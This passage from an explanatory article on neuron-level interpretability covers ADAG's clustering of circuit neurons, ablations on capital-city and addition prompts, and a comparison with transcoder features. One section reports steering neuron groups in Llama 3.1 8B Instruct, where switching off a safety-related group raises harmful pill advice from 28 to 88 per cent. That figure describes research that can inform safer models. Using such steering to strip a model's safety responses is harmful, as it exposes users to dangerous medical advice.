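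The selection also relied on Transluce's automatic descriptions, which can miss what a neuron does on a particular task. The description of L17/N4140's positive activations is about words for qualities or categories, with no mention of plurals. Arora and colleagues found a clearer case in addition problems, where L28/N10436 contributes to the answer almost only when the sum ends in 7. That neuron's description is about years in the context of US presidents, and the only hint of its role in addition is that both example years end in 7.

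They found that neuron without using its description. They labelled 10,000 addition problems by the last digit of the sum, then checked how well each neuron's attribution separated one group, such as sums ending in 7, from the rest. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a random problem in the group has a higher attribution than a random problem outside it. A neuron that doesn't separate the groups scores 0.5, and L28/N10436 scored 0.99. As a control, they looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing by 3 or 7, which shouldn't help with decimal addition, and found none. This approach requires guessing what the model calculates, but it tests the guess on the task itself.

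### Grouping neurons automatically

In their later paper, *ADAG*, Arora and colleagues replaced the manual selection with an automatic procedure. It gives every neuron in the circuit two profiles on each prompt. The input profile lists how much each word of the prompt contributed to the neuron's activation, and the output profile lists how much the neuron contributed to each of the top five token scores. The procedure then groups neurons with similar profiles.

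For each pair of neurons, it calculates the cosine similarity of the input profiles, a, and of the output profiles, b. It sets negative values to zero and combines the two with a harmonic mean:

similarity = 2ab ÷ (a + b)

If a is 0.9 and b is 0.6, the similarity is 0.72. If b is 0.1, the similarity drops to 0.18, whereas an ordinary average would be 0.5. If b is negative, the similarity is zero. This prevents the procedure from grouping neurons that have the same triggers but opposite effects, the problem described in the previous section. The procedure averages the similarity over all prompts where both neurons are in the circuit, then uses spectral clustering, a standard method for dividing a network into closely linked groups. The user has to choose the number of groups.

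With 64 groups on the capitals questions, no pair within a group had entirely opposite effects. With k-means, a common clustering method, 10.3 per cent of pairs did, and the group sizes were much more uneven. However, the groups are not very distinct. Their silhouette score, which runs from −1 to 1 and is high when groups are compact and well separated, was only 0.19.

To label a group, a language model describes its average input and output profiles, and a second model predicts the profiles from that description, much as in OpenAI's simulation method. Arora and colleagues compared these automatic labels with an expert's labels for eight groups they had assembled by hand. On input profiles, the expert's labels averaged 0.779 and the automatic labels 0.774. On output profiles, they averaged 0.648 and 0.812. The automatic labels were the best of 20 attempts and were scored on the same prompts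 used to write them, so these scores don't show whether a label would fit other text.

### What happened when they ablated the groups

Arora and colleagues ablated the groups one at a time on three of the questions. On the Dallas question, the model normally answers "Austin" with a probability of 96.5 per cent. Of the 25 groups they list for it, 22 changed this by less than 2.5 percentage points. A group labelled "Dallas Texas" reduced it to 52.7 per cent, with "Oklahoma" next at 22.1 per cent. Two other groups show how much an effect can depend on the question:

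| Group ablated | Answer should be Austin | Answer should be Sacramento | Answer should be Atlanta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical group with little effect | Austin 96.5% | Sacramento 93.4% | Georgia 62.9%, Atlanta 33.6% |
| "Capital city first token" | Texas 93.4% | California 87.1% | Georgia 96.5% |
| "State name bias" | Austin 94.1% | Sacramento 74.2%, Los 14.6% | Atlanta 43.6%, Georgia 34.0% |

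The first row suggests that the model normally gets the third question wrong by naming the state. Ablating the "state name bias" group makes the correct answer the most likely one, which fits its label. But on the second question, the same ablation makes the correct answer less likely and "Los", presumably the start of "Los Angeles", more likely. A bias towards state names wouldn't explain this. The "capital city first token" group, by contrast, has the same effect on all three questions, and steering L23/N8079 has that effect too.

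The labels are less reliable than their scores suggest. Two tables in *ADAG* list what appear to be the same 64 groups with different labels. One group is "not[factual city answers]" in the first table and "not[Phoenix Arizona]" in the second ("not" means the group suppresses those tokens). The description of another group's input begins with the meaningless string "mustacheardownloader". In a repeat of the experiment with Qwen3 32B, ablating a group labelled "Sacramento S-capitals" reduced the probability of "Austin" from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent, so that group isn't limited to capitals beginning with S.

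Arora and colleagues also tried the procedure on a more practical problem, a prompt that sometimes gets Llama 3.1 8B Instruct to give dangerous advice about taking pills. They traced 150 variants of the prompt and divided the neurons into 20 groups. They then steered each group on the original prompt, which produced harmful answers 28 per cent of the time, and generated 50 answers for each setting. They report the results for five of the groups:

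| Group | Correlation with harmful answers across variants | Harmful with group off | Harmful with group doubled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pills safety redirect | −0.70 | 88% | 20% |
| Ridiculous-to-introductory | 0.71 | 12% | 90% |
| Medication safety deflection | −0.57 | 0% | 38% |
| Urgent medication reminders | −0.41 | 0% | 52% |
| Unsafe pill advice framing | 0.24 | 56% | 38% |

The first two groups behave as expected. The first responds to the word "pills" and seems to prompt a safe answer, so turning it off makes harmful answers much more common. The second responds to the word "ridiculous" in the user's complaint about earlier advice and has the opposite effect, which shows that this word makes the model less cautious.

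The other three groups don't behave as their labels or correlations suggest. Turning off "medication safety deflection" eliminated harmful answers, although the label suggests it would make them more common. Arora and colleagues think "urgent medication reminders" is involved in following instructions in general. Someone who relied on the labels to make the model safer could easily have steered these groups in the wrong direction.

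Another limit is that steering a single group of neurons may not change the model's answer. Arora and colleagues traced all 10,000 addition problems, which took about six hours on four GPUs, and divided the neurons into 256 groups. For 18 + 24, they found groups that were active when the sum was even or close to 42, but neither turning off nor doubling any single group changed the answer. The model probably combines many rough rules, so it can still get the right answer without one of them. In such cases, one has to steer several groups together.

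### Neurons and learned features

Lindsey and colleagues built their circuits from the features of a cross-layer transcoder, a trained network whose units read the stream at one layer and help imitate the MLPs of that layer and later ones. Arora and colleagues found comparable groups of neurons for the Dallas question without training anything. It's encouraging that both studies found an intermediate step through Texas, since they used different models and different units. However, neither shows which kind of unit gives the better account. The agreement tests compared neurons only with SAE features, and Arora and colleagues note that the researchers who introduced the cross-layer method didn't report results for it with neurons in place of the learned features.

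Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, came closer to a direct comparison. They traced 100 questions about capitals through one model, Gemma-2-2B, using both its neurons and the features of ordinary single-layer transcoders. Their grouping method is simpler than ADAG's. They give GPT-5 mini a list of the units' descriptions and ask it to sort them into groups relevant to the prompt, leaving out any that don't belong. Labelling one of these graphs by machine costs about five cents, while labelling it by hand takes a researcher one to two hours.

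With transcoder features, the method produced a group for the correct state or country on 97 of the 100 questions. It placed 60.2 per cent of the features in a group, compared with only 21.6 per cent of the neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't correspond to a clean concept.

That may be true, but the percentages exaggerate the difference. The neuron graphs had about 148 units each and the transcoder graphs about 45, because the researchers kept the top 150 neurons and used a separate cut-off for features. The number of units in groups was similar, at 32 neurons and 27 features. Many of the ungrouped neurons probably had less influence on the answer. A fairer test would choose cut-offs that make both kinds of circuit equally faithful.

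Learned features don't solve the labelling problem either. Patel and colleagues applied their method to about 200 addition problems, again with transcoder features, and had a language model classify the 1,885 group labels. Only 12 described any step of the arithmetic, while most described something visible in the prompt, such as a digit or the plus sign. Yet on a sample of 20 of the problems, a language model could pick a group's own feature out of ten descriptions 87 per cent of the time. A high score on this test shows that the members of a group have something in common, which can be true even if the label doesn't describe how the model gets its answer.
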